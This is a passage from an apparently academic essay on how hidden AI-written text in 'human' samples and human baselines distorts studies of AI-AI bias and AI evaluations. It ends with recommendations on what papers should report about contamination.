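The gap is largest for the products, whose human text has the weakest provenance. The 2024 version by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *AI-AI Bias*, already used 109 scraped listings, so sellers presumably wrote them by July of that year. ChatGPT had been available for more than a year and a half by then, so they could have used it. In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) say that sellers often hire professionals to write such descriptions, but copywriters had AI tools early.

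Contamination can't explain the result, though. If both descriptions in a pair are AI-written, a judge should choose each about half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. If 10% of the listings were AI-written, the AI judges' true rate would be 93% and the people's 34%, so the gap would grow from 53 to 59 points. The 89% also limits how much contamination there could have been. Even a judge that always preferred AI text to human text would average less than 89% if more than 22% of the listings were AI-written. (This assumes that GPT-4's descriptions had no advantage over other AI descriptions.)

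Text from any popular model in the human sample would dilute the result, because judges mostly share a taste for AI text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that judges chose their own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from their general preferences. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the study could have missed a small preference for their own model's text.

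Żatuchin's analysis also shows that the order of the descriptions can affect the result more than contamination does. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, it chose the same position in 72% of the pairs even after the two texts swapped places, so position decided those pairs. It chose its own description in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the remaining pairs. Showing each pair in both orders keeps position bias from favouring either side, but the bias still pulls the result towards 50%.

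The human judges are a weaker point. Laurito and colleagues used only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and describe this part as preliminary. If a chatbot had made a fifth of the judges' product choices, and preferred AI text 89% of the time, the humans would really have preferred AI text 23% of the time instead of 36%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and if it did, the bias was even larger than reported.

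Screening the human listings with a detector could exaggerate the bias. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) points out that the judges saw no label showing who had written each text. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the judges may have reacted only to an AI style. If so, a detector, which also reacts to style, would remove the human listings that AI judges like best and leave those they like least. Old text, such as the résumés in Xu and colleagues' study, is safer.

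### Human baselines in evaluations

The human score in an evaluation is also distorted if participants use AI. Suppose unaided people would score 60% on a test and a model scores 90%. If a fifth of the participants submit the model's answers, the human baseline becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 24. On a test where people do better than the model, secret AI use lowers the baseline and makes the model look closer to human level than it is. Given how often paid online workers have used AI, researchers who recruit them without supervising them can't assume that the score measures unaided performance.

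Contamination favours a model more when the evaluation measures its agreement with people. If a model gives the same moral judgement as a person 75% of the time, and a fifth of the "human" judgements come from that model, the measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%. The same error arises when researchers check AI graders against human grades. Contamination biases these results towards the claim that the model is humanlike, so researchers can't treat them as conservative.

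The clearest documented case comes from translation and predates ChatGPT. Many evaluations score a translation system by how closely its output matches a professional's reference translation. If the professional copied the reference from one company's system, that system gets an unfair advantage. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes an automatic check that compared each professional translation with the output of commercial systems. If more than 10% of the sentences in a set looked copied, translators had to redo the set. According to the paper, the checks reduced copying, so some professionals had evidently been doing it.

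For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), ten professional linguists translated news into German. They were not allowed to use machine translation, and their software blocked them from copying the source text or pasting into the translation. They could still have retyped a machine translation.

Some tasks don't need a human baseline. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 texts, images and recordings that leading systems translate badly, each with rules written by contributors. In one example, an English sentence says that two nurses share the men's 100-metre record, and the rule forbids the feminine Czech word for "nurse". A translation passes if it satisfies every rule, regardless of how closely it resembles a human version, so the score doesn't depend on whether the sample translation is purely human. But the score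 doesn't measure how well a system translates ordinary text, because contributors chose the examples for their difficulty.

### People with AI as the baseline

Sometimes the right comparison is with people who use AI. If a company's translators already use AI, and the company wants to know whether a model could do the work alone, it should compare the model with those translators using their usual tools. A comparison with unaided translators wouldn't show whether the model could match the company's current work.

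An unaided professional is also no longer a safe upper limit in translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert ratings from annual translation contests, which ranked the human reference alongside the machine systems. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked no higher than second in any of three pairs. Experts also marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the contest. A system that beats such a reference may still be worse than a good translator using AI.

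A contaminated sample can't serve as a baseline for people working with AI. The 66% in the earlier example averages the results of unaided people and people who copied a model's answers. It doesn't show how well people do with AI help, because nobody knows who used it, how, or with which model. A proper baseline requires giving every participant the same tools and recording how they use them.

If the budget allows, it is best to test unaided people, people with a named model, and the model alone, as Moon and colleagues did in parts of their study. Randomly assigning people to the first two groups prevents differences between participants from affecting the result. The fork test lacked this protection because Moon and colleagues recruited its GPT-4 group separately. The baseline of people with AI will also become outdated quickly. The GPT-4 group used a version from June 2023, so its results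 are weak evidence about people working with the models of late 2026.

### What a paper should report

Readers can rarely judge a human baseline from what papers publish about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one gave the time limit for the people tested and only one gave their screen resolution.

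*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI knowledge in chemistry and biology, asks for much more, including the number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment and incentives, the time they had, and the resources they could use, such as the internet. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading AI developers with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how researchers made the human and AI conditions comparable.

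"Internet access" is too vague for a human control group today, because it may include a chatbot. A paper that compares AI with people should report:

- which kinds of AI help its definition of "human-written" allows, including translation and grammar correction
- where the texts came from, when someone else first saved them, and how many lack such evidence
- for new texts or answers, which tools people could use, whether anyone watched them, and how many people refused or were excluded
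- any detector used for screening, with its version, threshold and run date, and the number of texts it removed
- the likely range of contamination, separately for each group that the study compares
- the main result at both ends of that range

For example, a study of superlatives in product descriptions could state: "The human sample is 2,000 English descriptions that the Internet Archive captured before June 2020. We did not screen them with a detector, and some may be machine translations. Superlatives appear in 30% of the human sample and 45% of the AI descriptions. If up to 2% of the human sample were machine-written, the rate in the human-written descriptions would be between 28.6% and 30.6%."
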